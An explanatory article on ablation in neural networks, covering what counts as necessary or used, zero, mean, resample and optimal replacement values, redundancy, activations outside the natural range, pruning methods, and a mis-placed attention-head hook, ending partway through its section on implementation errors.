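# Ablation as a test of functional necessity in neural networks

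## What ablation tests and what counts as central or necessary

Ablation is the removal or suspension of part of a trained artificial neural network to measure what the network can no longer do. The logic comes from the study of brain damage. If a patient loses a piece of brain tissue and an ability with it, the tissue was presumably involved in that ability. Researchers use ablation to find which parts of a network an ability depends on, and engineers use it to find parts they can delete to save computation.

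A component's position in the wiring diagram often does not predict the effect of ablating it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained a small network of four modules that communicate through a shared channel, called a workspace. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message, the messages compete, and the workspace broadcasts the resulting mixture to all the modules. The workspace is central to this design, but two trained copies hardly needed it. Both answered every test question correctly with the workspace intact. When He and Wu replaced everything the modules received from it with zeros, 2,017 of 2,048 answers remained correct. When they instead gave the modules the broadcast from a different input, none of the 2,048 answers changed. One module had access to all the facts in the input, so it looked them up one after another without needing the others.

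The workspace in that network was nearly idle. The small loss alone would not have proved this, because some networks regularly use a channel yet lose little when it is removed. Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing terms that sound interchangeable, such as "central", "important", "necessary" and "used".

### The parts of a network

A neural network computes by passing numbers through many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close enough to the desired ones. An ablation experiment starts after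 training and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, adds a few parts to this picture. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it in two steps. First the attention heads move information between tokens: a head at one position gives every position up to its own a weight, which together make up its attention pattern, and collects information from those positions in those proportions. Then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), a small network of ordinary neurons, works on each token's vector separately. If *x* is the stream before a block and *f*(*x*) is what the block computes from it, the stream afterwards is

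*x*′ = *x* + *f*(*x*).

Setting a transformer layer's contribution *f*(*x*) to zero removes one term from a long sum but leaves the layer's input *x* intact, so later layers still receive it. In a network whose layers form a plain chain, deleting a layer cuts the only path from input to output.

Researchers can ablate parts of any size, such as a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations. "Component" here means any of these parts.

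### From brain lesions to trained networks

Much of neurologists' early knowledge of what different brain regions do came from injuries. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence and many of his older memories but could no longer form lasting new ones, and neurologists concluded that the missing tissue helps to form them. Such patients are rare, their injuries are rarely precise, and nobody can restore the lost tissue. Artificial networks remove most of these obstacles. As Barrett, Morcos and Macke pointed out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a researcher can record every unit, knows all the connections, and can silence any unit exactly.

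*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of "ablation" for technical systems to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding programs, Newell proposed removing parts of a program to learn what each contributes, since even the engineers who build a complex system often do not know. He required that the system degrade gracefully, that is, keep working to some extent with a part missing. If the loss of any part stops the whole program, every part gets the same score and the experiment cannot rank them. Neural networks tend to present the opposite problem, because many of their components look dispensable when tested. Barrett and colleagues (2018) cited ablation studies in which more than 85 per cent of a network's parameters could be removed with minimal loss of performance. The same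 problem persists in newer networks.

In machine-learning papers, "ablation study" more often means training the model again without some design feature and comparing the scores. *ABLATOR* (2023), for example, compared 2,337 models that varied in architecture, training settings and data preparation.

The two exercises can rank the same components differently. DETR, a transformer from 2020 that finds objects in images, has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that produces the detections. Its developers had found that a version without encoder blocks scored 3.9 percentage points lower, while taking the predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered the score by 8.2 points. From such figures, Hütten and colleagues expected decoder attention to be the most sensitive part of the finished network and the encoder's self-attention the least. They then zeroed randomly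 chosen portions of the attention weights in a trained DETR, with 100 random draws per setting. The encoder's self-attention proved the most sensitive, as zeroing half of its weights lowered localisation quality by 39 points, compared with 26 points for the decoder's attention to the image.

These numbers are not exactly comparable, because the two teams used different scores and removed different amounts, but there is good reason to expect a gap. A network trained without an encoder learns to work without one, while a network that loses part of its encoder after training has no further training in which to adjust. Retraining therefore tests whether the design needs the part, while ablation tests whether this particular trained network depends on it.

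### The ablation effect

Let *L* be the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. The ablation effect of a component *c* is

Δ(*c*) = *L*(network without *c*) − *L*(intact network).

A positive Δ means that performance on a task fell when the component was removed, so the component counts as necessary for that task. But the formula leaves several things unspecified, and each can change the conclusion.

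Whether a component is necessary depends most obviously on the task. He and Wu's main network splits its information between two modules, one for who holds each object and one for where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both modules, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that a single module could answer.

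The result also depends on what is scored. Hütten and colleagues zeroed increasing shares of the weights through which DETR's decoder attends to the image. Box placement got steadily worse, but object classification held up until they had zeroed 50 per cent. Zeroing 30 per cent in a single decoder block even improved classification slightly, by up to 1.3 points. A study that scored only classification would have concluded that these weights were unnecessary or even harmful.

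Running the network without *c* also requires choosing a value to replace *c*'s output, since the rest of the network still needs an input in its place. Researchers usually choose zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. They also use the component's average value or its value on another input.

Finally there is the state of everything else. If *S* is a set of components that the experimenter has already removed, the effect of removing *c* on top of them is

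Δ(*c* | *S*) = *L*(network without *S* and *c*) − *L*(network without *S*),

and nothing forces this to equal Δ(*c*). It can even have the opposite sign. In the 1960s the neuroscientist James Sprague found that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side ignored things in half of their field of view, and that a second lesion, in the midbrain on the other side, brought much of the lost orienting back. On an intact brain nobody would expect that second operation to help.

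### Two units that carry the same signal

A toy network shows exactly how the effect of ablating one component depends on the others. Suppose half the images in a test set contain a cat, and the signal *s* is 1 when there is a cat and 0 otherwise. Two units, *a* and *b*, both carry *s*, and the network outputs *y* = max(*a*, *b*). It reports a cat whenever *y* is greater than ½. The table gives the average squared difference between *y* and *s*, and the share of correct reports.

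| Intervention | Squared error | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Set *a* to 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Set *a* to its average, ½ | 0.125 | 100% |
| Set *a* and *b* to 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Set *a* and *b* to ½ | 0.25 | 50% |

Setting *a* to zero costs nothing, and by symmetry the same holds for *b*. Someone who tested the units one at a time and added up the results would predict that the pair is worthless. Set both to zero, however, and the network never reports a cat, which is no better than guessing. In the notation above, Δ(*a*) = 0 but Δ(*a* | {*b*}) = 0.5. Here *b* is a backup component for *a*, and the other way round. (Averaging a component's effect over many such states of the others is the idea behind Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit.)

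In the third row, *a* is fixed at ½, so the output cannot drop below ½ on images without a cat. The squared error therefore rises, although every report stays correct. Even in a network of two units, whether *a* counts as necessary on its own depends on both the replacement value and the score.

We can test whether *a* is used by running the network on an image without a cat while giving *a* the value it had on an image with one. The output changes from 0 to 1, which shows that the content of *a* can reach the output. This operation is called a transplant, or activation patching. Removing a third unit whose connection to the output has weight zero also leaves the output unchanged, but no transplant into that unit could change the output. A transplant can also fail to reveal that a unit is used. For example, copying a 0 from an image without a cat into *a* has no effect while *b* is at 1.

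Trained networks hold information redundantly on a much larger scale. *Refit the Probe* (2026) fits a probe (a small classifier that reads a fact off a network's activations), deletes the direction the probe relies on, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all of these directions at once reversed the conclusion drawn from deleting only one. In models of 130 and 160 million parameters, it removed most of the performance on a parity task. The control was to delete an equal number of random directions, since deleting many directions does damage whatever they carry. Redundancy also limited the test. The information could be spread over 768 channels, and probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 test cases before the procedure reached its limit on deleted directions, so the losses may understate how much the networks rely on the information.

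### Necessity, sufficiency, use and importance

A set of components is sufficient for a task if performance survives when everything outside the set is removed. In the toy network, either unit is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. In a chain, every link is necessary but none is sufficient alone. One common way to find a sufficient set is to keep deleting components as long as the behaviour stays above some threshold. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which covers simulations built from maps of real neural wiring, notes that this greedy method has produced compact circuits for particular behaviours, but that each run gives a single workable solution and leaves the wider trade-off between size and quality unexplored.

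A network can contain several sets of neurons that are each sufficient for a task. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines one such set in BERT, a language model from 2018. The activations of these neurons are enough to help tell machine-written text from human text, but replacing them with their averages hardly affected a classifier trained on BERT's activations. For five of the six text generators tested, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, close to the drop from replacing random neurons (0.00 to 0.06 points). For the sixth, accuracy fell clearly, by 1.06 points.

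A component is used, whether or not it is necessary, if its content makes a difference to what the network computes. He and Wu built a network to show how far use and necessity can diverge. They gave the two knowledge-holding modules a second route beside the workspace, and during training they switched the workspace off on half of the examples so that either route would be enough. Zeroing the workspace in the two finished models lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512. They then replaced the workspace's message with one from a different input. In 76 and 134 cases, the network gave the answer that follows from combining the transplanted message with the receiving module's own facts, while random noise of matching size produced that answer in only 3 and 2 cases. Ablation alone would have correctly shown that the workspace was nearly unnecessary, but would have missed that the models were using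 it.

A large loss in performance after ablation does not show what the component contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to sums with clock times by 1.875 nats, which corresponds to making that answer about six and a half times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model processed the question reversed 82 per cent of the damage. These results do not establish that the head stores the instruction to add or subtract.

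Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But an activation from a question that called for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying broader information about the context, not the operation itself. This shows that a head's necessity does not establish its role. However, the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so the results do not rule out that some other head encodes the operation.

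"Importance" is the loosest of these words. It usually means the size of the ablation effect, which makes it a matter of degree. In work on pruning, where engineers delete parts to shrink a network, it can also mean any easily computed score that predicts which parts can be removed. Barrett and colleagues cite the summed size of the weights as one of the best such predictors in the image networks of the time.

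### Structural centrality and prominence in activity

Structural centrality is prominence that one can identify without ablating anything. A component can be central by position, because many or all paths from input to output run through it. Its position can guarantee a limit on how well the network performs without it only if no path bypasses it. He and Wu's main network meets that condition because the workspace is the only link between its modules. With the link off, a module's answer can depend only on the question and the module's own memory, and He and Wu prove that accuracy then cannot exceed that of the best predictor with that much information. Most transformers offer no such guarantee, because the residual stream bypasses every block. Self-attention is in every block of DETR's decoder, yet zeroing half of its weights made almost no difference. Hütten and colleagues suggest that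 the residual connections already give the next attention step enough information.

Connectivity is a different measure of centrality. A hub has unusually many or unusually strong connections, wherever it lies in the network. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) compares removing hubs with removing equally many random neurons, and with removing as many random connections as the hubs had. One score, the coherence of the network's activity measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, peaked at about 20 in the intact network, 17 without the random neurons, 13 without the random connections, and 11 without the hubs. Removing hubs therefore had a larger effect than either matched random removal, though most of that effect seems to come from the number of connections lost. This is weak evidence about trained networks,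 because the score measures coherence rather than accuracy at a learned task.

A component can also be central, as a workspace is, because of its breadth of coupling, which is the number of different parts of the network that write to it or read from it. A neuron with a thousand connections to one neighbouring layer is a hub with narrow coupling, while a thin channel that joins four otherwise separate modules has broad coupling despite having few connections.

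People also assume components are necessary because of what they do while the network runs. A neuron may have a very large activation that is the same on every input. Setting it to zero could severely impair the network, but setting it to its average changes nothing, because its activation doesn't distinguish one input from another. An attention head may put nearly all its weight on a single earlier word, which stands out in a plot, yet add almost nothing to the residual stream if the vector it collects there is close to zero.

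Selective responses have misled people the longest. Neuroscience has traditionally favoured neurons with clear preferences, such as cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. But Barrett and colleagues describe ablation experiments on image classifiers in which how strongly a unit preferred one class had little to do with how far accuracy fell without it. A later analysis scored each unit by the accuracy drop in the class that suffered most, and found a significant but weak correlation with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant. These networks were small by present standards, but in the 2026 BERT result, too, a classifier could do without neurons that clearly carried a signal.

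## Ways of removing a component

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. Researchers usually insert the replacement with a hook, a piece of code that overwrites an activation during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). The hook has to be placed at exactly the right point in the computation. Removing it restores the original network.

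Let *t* be an input, *h*(*t*) the component's activation on that input, and *M*(*t*) the network's output. Let *M*(*t*; *r*) be the output when the hook replaces *h*(*t*) with *r* and the later layers run using that replacement. Most ablation methods differ only in the choice of *r*.

### The common interventions

In the table, *t*′ is another input drawn at random, *u* is a copy of *t* with only the words that matter to the task changed, ε is random noise, and *d* is a unit vector.

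| Intervention | Replacement | What it deletes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | *r* = 0 | The whole output, including any constant part | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | *r* = average of *h*(*t*′) over a dataset | All variation between inputs | The constant part |
| Resample ablation | *r* = *h*(*t*′) | The link to the current input | A value from the normal range, with information about the wrong input |
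| Counterfactual ablation | *r* = *h*(*u*) | What the changed words contributed | Everything that *t* and *u* share |
| Noise ablation | *r* = *h*(*t*) + ε | Detail that is small compared with the noise | A blurred copy of the signal |
| Projecting out a direction | *r* = *h*(*t*) − (*h*(*t*)·*d*)*d* | The part of the activation along *d* | Everything at right angles to *d* |
| Uniform attention | Weight 1/*i* on each of the *i* positions the head can read | The head's choice of where to look | The plain average of what it could have read |
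| Skipping a layer | *x*′ = *x* | Everything the layer adds to the residual stream | The stream as it came in |

Zero ablation is popular partly because it needs no data. Zero is also the obvious replacement for a single weight, since a connection with weight zero transmits nothing. The choice of replacement can still matter when an experimenter ablates many weights at once. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares zero with three kinds of average as the replacement for damaged weights in a model of about one billion parameters. Of the three, the average of the whole weight matrix gave text closest to the zeroed model's, while averages of single rows or columns made the text more variable.

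Mean ablation requires a dataset to average over. Averaging over general text removes information specific to the task, but averaging over the task's own prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common. For example, a component that only indicates that the prompt is a sum has the same activation on every sum, so mean ablation over sums doesn't change its activation and makes the component look unnecessary.

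The average can also retain information about a specific prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) took a separate average at each token position. They noticed that the average at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone and so identifies it. They therefore pooled the late positions.

Resampling is simple to carry out. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) runs 25 inputs together and shifts the activations along by one place, so that each input receives its neighbour's. If the neighbour is a sentence of a different length and structure, the replacement carries a lot of irrelevant information. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by taking the replacement from an input that differs in as few words as possible, but it requires a task in which someone can construct such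 an input. Li and Janson give "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" as a pair that fails, because the extra word shifts every later token by one position.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the current input, and partial if it does. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, while noise and counterfactual ablation are partial. A small effect from a partial ablation may mean only that the replacement kept enough of the original signal.

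Uniform attention also removes only part of what a head does. If *v*ⱼ is what the head would collect from position *j*, then under uniform attention the head returns (*v*₁ + … + *v*ᵢ)/*i* at position *i*, which still contains information about every earlier word. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the head's selectivity was dispensable, but not whether the whole head was.

The projection formula in the table sets the activation's component along the chosen direction *d* to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A variant, *h* − ((*h* − μ)·*d*)*d*, sets that component to its average instead, where μ is the average activation. The two versions differ in the same way as zero and mean ablation.

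Skipping a layer is equivalent to zero-ablating its attention heads and MLP block, so it also removes any constant that the layer adds on every input.

### Two neurons for which the replacement decides the result

Consider a neuron whose activation always lies between 9.8 and 10.2. The layers after it learned their weights in the presence of a number close to 10, so the neuron works as a constant with a slight ripple. Suppose that the output depends linearly on the neuron, with weight 1. If *h̄* is the average activation, replacing the neuron with a constant *r* changes the output by an average squared amount of

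Var(*h*) + (*h̄* − *r*)².

The variance measures what the neuron contributes by varying with the input, and the second term measures only how far *r* is from the mean activation. If activations are spread evenly over the range, the variance is about 0.013. Mean ablation sets *r* = 10, so its mean squared error equals the variance. Zero ablation has an error of 100.013, about 7,500 times as large, nearly all of it from removing a constant that carried no information about the input. Resampling has an error of about 0.027, twice the variance, because the replacement value also varies.

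Suppose a neuron's activation is always −5 or +5, each half the time. Its mean is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both set it to 0, a value it never takes. The effect depends on what later layers compute from that value.

Suppose a neuron's activation *h* is 5 or −5 equally often, and later units use only its size. One unit computes max(0, *h*), another computes max(0, −*h*), and a third adds the two, which gives 5 on every input. This sum carries no information about the input, but mean ablation sets *h* to 0, so the sum falls to 0 and any computation that needs the constant 5 fails. Mean ablation therefore shows a large effect even though the network doesn't use the neuron's information about the input. Resampling replaces *h* with its value on another input, which leaves the sum at 5 and correctly shows no effect.

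If the later layers instead use the sign as a yes or no, resampling is the harsher method. It supplies the wrong sign half the time, which may make the network fully confident in a wrong answer. With the value set to 0, the network might give even odds, which is the sensible response to missing information. Li and Janson work through a similar case, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, for even odds and infinite for certainty in the wrong answer.

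Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* makes the same two points with an activation that stays between 100 and 102, and with activations that lie on a circle, so that their mean falls at the empty centre. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports such neurons in the attention heads of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Its plots show that most neurons' activations were centred on zero, but a minority were not, and one neuron's activations had two peaks, both away from zero.

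Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. They then ablated a random half of the attention neurons in each of four models. In Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, next-word accuracy fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with peak values, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros. It fell to between 18 and 27 per cent with resampled values, but these came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so this was a harsh test of resampling. In an image model, the results for peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa with 90 per cent of the neurons ablated, zeros gave the highest accuracy of the three constants and peak values the lowest.

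The best constant to use as a replacement varies from model to model, partly because units' average activations are further from zero in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablates the 1 per cent of units that respond most to grammatical agreement, replacing their activations first with zero and then with a single average over all units. In five of the seven models, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. Average activations in those models are around 0.0001 or less, so the two replacement values were almost identical. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement value as a dose on a continuous scale, on which zero is seldom the neutral point.

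### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed to stop guessing at the neutral value and compute it. Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

*r*\* = the *r* that minimises the average over *t* of ℓ(*M*(*t*; *r*), *M*(*t*)).

Here ℓ measures how far the ablated network's predictions depart from those of the intact network. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. No formula gives *r*\* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, keeping all the weights fixed. If the network is linear in the component and the loss is a squared difference, *r*\* is the mean. Optimal ablation therefore extends mean ablation to networks that are not linear in the component.

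The argument for it starts from two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. In deletion, the later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. In what Li and Janson call spoofing, the replacement inserts false information. This may make the network treat the input as a different input. It may also contradict what the remaining components carry, producing activations that never arose in training and that training therefore did not constrain. A researcher who wants to know how much the component's information matters is interested only in deletion.

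Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the current input, so if one total method raises the loss more than another, deletion cannot explain the difference. No total method raises the loss less than optimal ablation, which by definition uses the best fixed replacement. Resample ablation draws its replacement at random, so its loss is the average of the losses for the constants it draws, and an average is never lower than the minimum. Any increase in loss from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond the increase from optimal ablation is therefore due to spoofing.

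Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, one at a time. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another by supplying the recipient's name. For the counterfactual inputs, they swapped in different names.

| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
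|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, about nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect and two-thirds of the mean-ablation effect were spoofing by this definition. Optimal ablation is guaranteed to have the lowest figures among the total methods, so those figures are not evidence in its favour. The last column is more informative, because it compares each method's ranking of the components with that of counterfactual ablation, which changes only the names and so is less likely to insert nonsense. Optimal ablation's ranking was the closest. Mean and resample ablation were not far behind, so someone who needs only a ranking loses less by using them than the average effects suggest. Zero ablation's poor results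 may be partly peculiar to GPT-2, whose averages are far from zero.

The gap matters more when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connections that is sufficient for a task, because they ablate almost all the other connections at once. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting each link from one component's output to one later input. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task. When they replaced the values carried by all other connections with optimal constants, the loss was 32 per cent lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than with mean ablation, and 88 per cent lower than with resampling.

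Li and Janson also scored a circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss, which would mean that the hand-traced circuit was poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-traced circuit had captured the important parts, and that its loss under the other methods included the effect of spoofing by the parts outside it.

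In a further test on GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, they hid the subject of a factual question, such as the Eiffel Tower in a question about its city, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored one group of layers at a time. Hiding the subject with noise reduced that probability from 30.6 per cent to 12.3. An optimal constant reduced it to 8.7 per cent, so the noise had probably let some of the information through. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, while no group of five recovered more than 20.2 per cent with the noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 with the noise. The optimal constant thus distinguished more clearly between the layers that mattered for recall and those that did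 not.

Optimal ablation may understate a component's role for two reasons. First, the search for the least harmful constant may find one that activates a mechanism the intact network never used for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. This argument is weak, because trained networks do contain backup components. Second, a constant carries information about the dataset, even though it carries none about the individual input. If the right answer is always "yes", the search can settle on a constant that pushes the network towards "yes". Optimal ablation can also overstate a component's role. If every possible value of the component conveys something definite, no constant is neutral and some spoofing remains.

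### Activations outside the natural range

Replacing a component's value with another that it ordinarily takes can still put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a geometric example. Suppose that two neurons' joint activations fill a disc of radius *R*, and that one input gives the point (*R*, 0), measured from the centre, while another gives (0, *R*). Copying the second neuron's value from the second input into the first gives (*R*, *R*). Each neuron ordinarily takes the value *R*, but this point is √2 × *R* from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only in such a box can each neuron take any of its values regardless of the other's value.

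Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in language models for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes of input, rebuilding an activation from a dictionary of learned features, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model behaved as the experimenter intended. They did not measure zero, mean or resample ablation, but the geometric argument applies to any method that changes some neurons and leaves the others unchanged.

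Moving an activation outside its natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later computations. If *h* is the activation, *v* the unnatural part of the change and *W* the next weight matrix, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* whenever *Wv* = 0. The change does harm when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that is silent on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, a network adds the outputs of three units and reports class A if the total score is above zero. On natural class A inputs, only the first or the second unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation makes the network report A, as intended, but for one of the two class B inputs the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit. Moving that activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations reduces the score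 to zero. The average of the two class A activations also scores zero, although each scores above zero separately, so a mean can fail to represent even its own class.

An unnatural state inflates an ablation effect when the disturbed computations ruin an answer that did not depend on the component's information, as with the zeroed neuron whose activation is normally near 10. It hides the effect when those computations happen to produce the right answer by a route the intact network does not use.

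A test can also miss an effect because it covers too few situations. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a context signal that favours a third class, C. After the intervention, the network still outputs A while the signal is below 0.75, but switches to C above that. On natural inputs, no signal below 1 produces C. An experimenter who tests only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

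Zeroing many components at once can also hide damage. In one model, *Through the Looking Glass* compares zero, mean and resample replacement for the components that its method had linked to a prediction. Removing those components gave similar measurements of 81, 74 and 75 per cent respectively. Keeping only those components and replacing all others preserved the prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeroing preserved it most often because it also removed the components that opposed the prediction. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to languages with little training data, reports a similar pattern. One group of heads in the 3-billion-parameter model kept 69.9 per cent of the full accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing that group alone lowered accuracy by only 5.59 per cent. Redundancy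 could explain this, as could removing heads that interfere with the task.

Requiring every ablation to stay within the natural range would be too strict. Li and Janson observe that a neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of its neighbours in the layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would not otherwise occur. A natural value can also mislead, as when the neuron at ±5 is given the wrong sign. Li and Janson, like Grant and colleagues, judge a replacement by its effect on later layers. In practice, this means trying several replacements and a wide range of contexts, and being suspicious of any effect that appears with only one of them.

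### Suspension, retraining and pruning

All these interventions suspend a component for the length of a forward pass. An engineer can also delete it for good and train what remains. Let θ be the weights of the rest of the network. Suspension measures the ablation effect Δ(*c*) with θ held fixed, and removal with retraining measures

min over θ′ of *L*(θ′, without *c*) − *L*(θ, with *c*).

A trained network may rely heavily on a part that it could largely have learned to do without, as with DETR's encoder. Retraining can leave the weights as they are, so its best possible result on the training data is never worse than that of suspension. A large loss that disappears after retraining means that the network relied on the component and then learned another way to do the task.

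Another option is to train the network to handle missing components. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at every training step, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is absent. This makes zero ablation a fairer test, but it also changes the network being studied. Li and Janson expect such training to spread each computation over many components, which would make single ablations look harmless. For the same reason, Nanda warns that ablation may be unreliable in models trained with dropout.

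Removal with retraining has its own history under the name of pruning. The basic procedure is to score every weight, delete those with the lowest scores, retrain the rest and repeat until performance suffers. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced a scoring rule that they named Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a weight *w*ₖ moves it from its trained value to zero. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, where its slope is zero, so the curvature determines how much the loss rises:

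*s*ₖ = ½ *H*ₖₖ *w*ₖ².

*H*ₖₖ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The score estimates the zero-ablation effect of every weight without ablating any of them, but it leaves out interactions between weights.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and David Stork published in 1992, uses the full matrix *H* of second derivatives, interactions included, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. Its score is

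*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ² / (2 [*H*⁻¹]ₖₖ).

A network with two weights illustrates the effect of the adjustment. Let both weights have curvature 1, let their interaction term be 0.9, and let the weight to be deleted equal 1. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that the loss will rise by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon increases the other weight by 0.9, and the loss rises by only 0.095. The network relied on the deleted weight for the full 0.5, but adjusting the other weight made up for about four-fifths of that.

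Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large networks. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues popularized a much cruder rule that deletes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest. Scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware because the machine still stores and multiplies them. Structured pruning therefore removes whole neurons, heads or layers, which usually reduces accuracy more. Some versions multiply each block's output by a trainable factor γ and add a trainable constant β. Once γ reaches zero, the block outputs only β, which is chosen to keep the loss low. Li and Janson note that this closely resembles optimal ablation, although engineers introduced it to save computation rather than to measure importance.

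For large language models, retraining became the most compute-intensive part of pruning, and two methods from 2023 avoid it. SparseGPT deletes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output close to the original. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights without adjusting the rest. Pruning with Wanda is therefore a joint zero ablation of the deleted weights, and the pruned model's accuracy measures how much the original relied on them. With SparseGPT, some of the accuracy may come from the adjustment.

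## Metrics, controls and implementation errors

An experimenter can choose a sensible replacement value and still reach the wrong conclusion. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating attention heads and found that it did not ablate any. Huang corrected the program and ran a complete experiment on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, with 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers). The mistakes Huang describes can occur in a transformer of any size.

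Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, as in "tree lamp fish door. tree lamp fish", and the model had to copy the fourth. Researchers call heads that do this kind of copying induction heads. Huang generated 200 of these prompts and, for comparison, 200 sums of two numbers between 1 and 20.

### A hook in the wrong place

In each attention block of GPT-2 small, every head produces 64 numbers per token. The block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Let *z*ₕ be the 64 numbers from head *h*, and *W*ₕ the 64 rows of the matrix that multiply them. Apart from a constant, the block's output is

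*z*₁*W*₁ + *z*₂*W*₂ + … + *z*₁₂*W*₁₂.

Each term in this sum has 768 dimensions, so the heads' outputs overlap after the projection, whereas each head's output occupies its own 64 dimensions before it. To zero-ablate head 3, the hook must therefore set *z*₃ to zero before the multiplication, which removes *z*₃*W*₃ from the output.

The faulty program hooked the output of the whole block and tried to remove head 3 by zeroing dimensions 129 to 192 of the summed output. This deleted all 12 heads' contributions to those 64 dimensions and kept head 3's contributions to the other 704.

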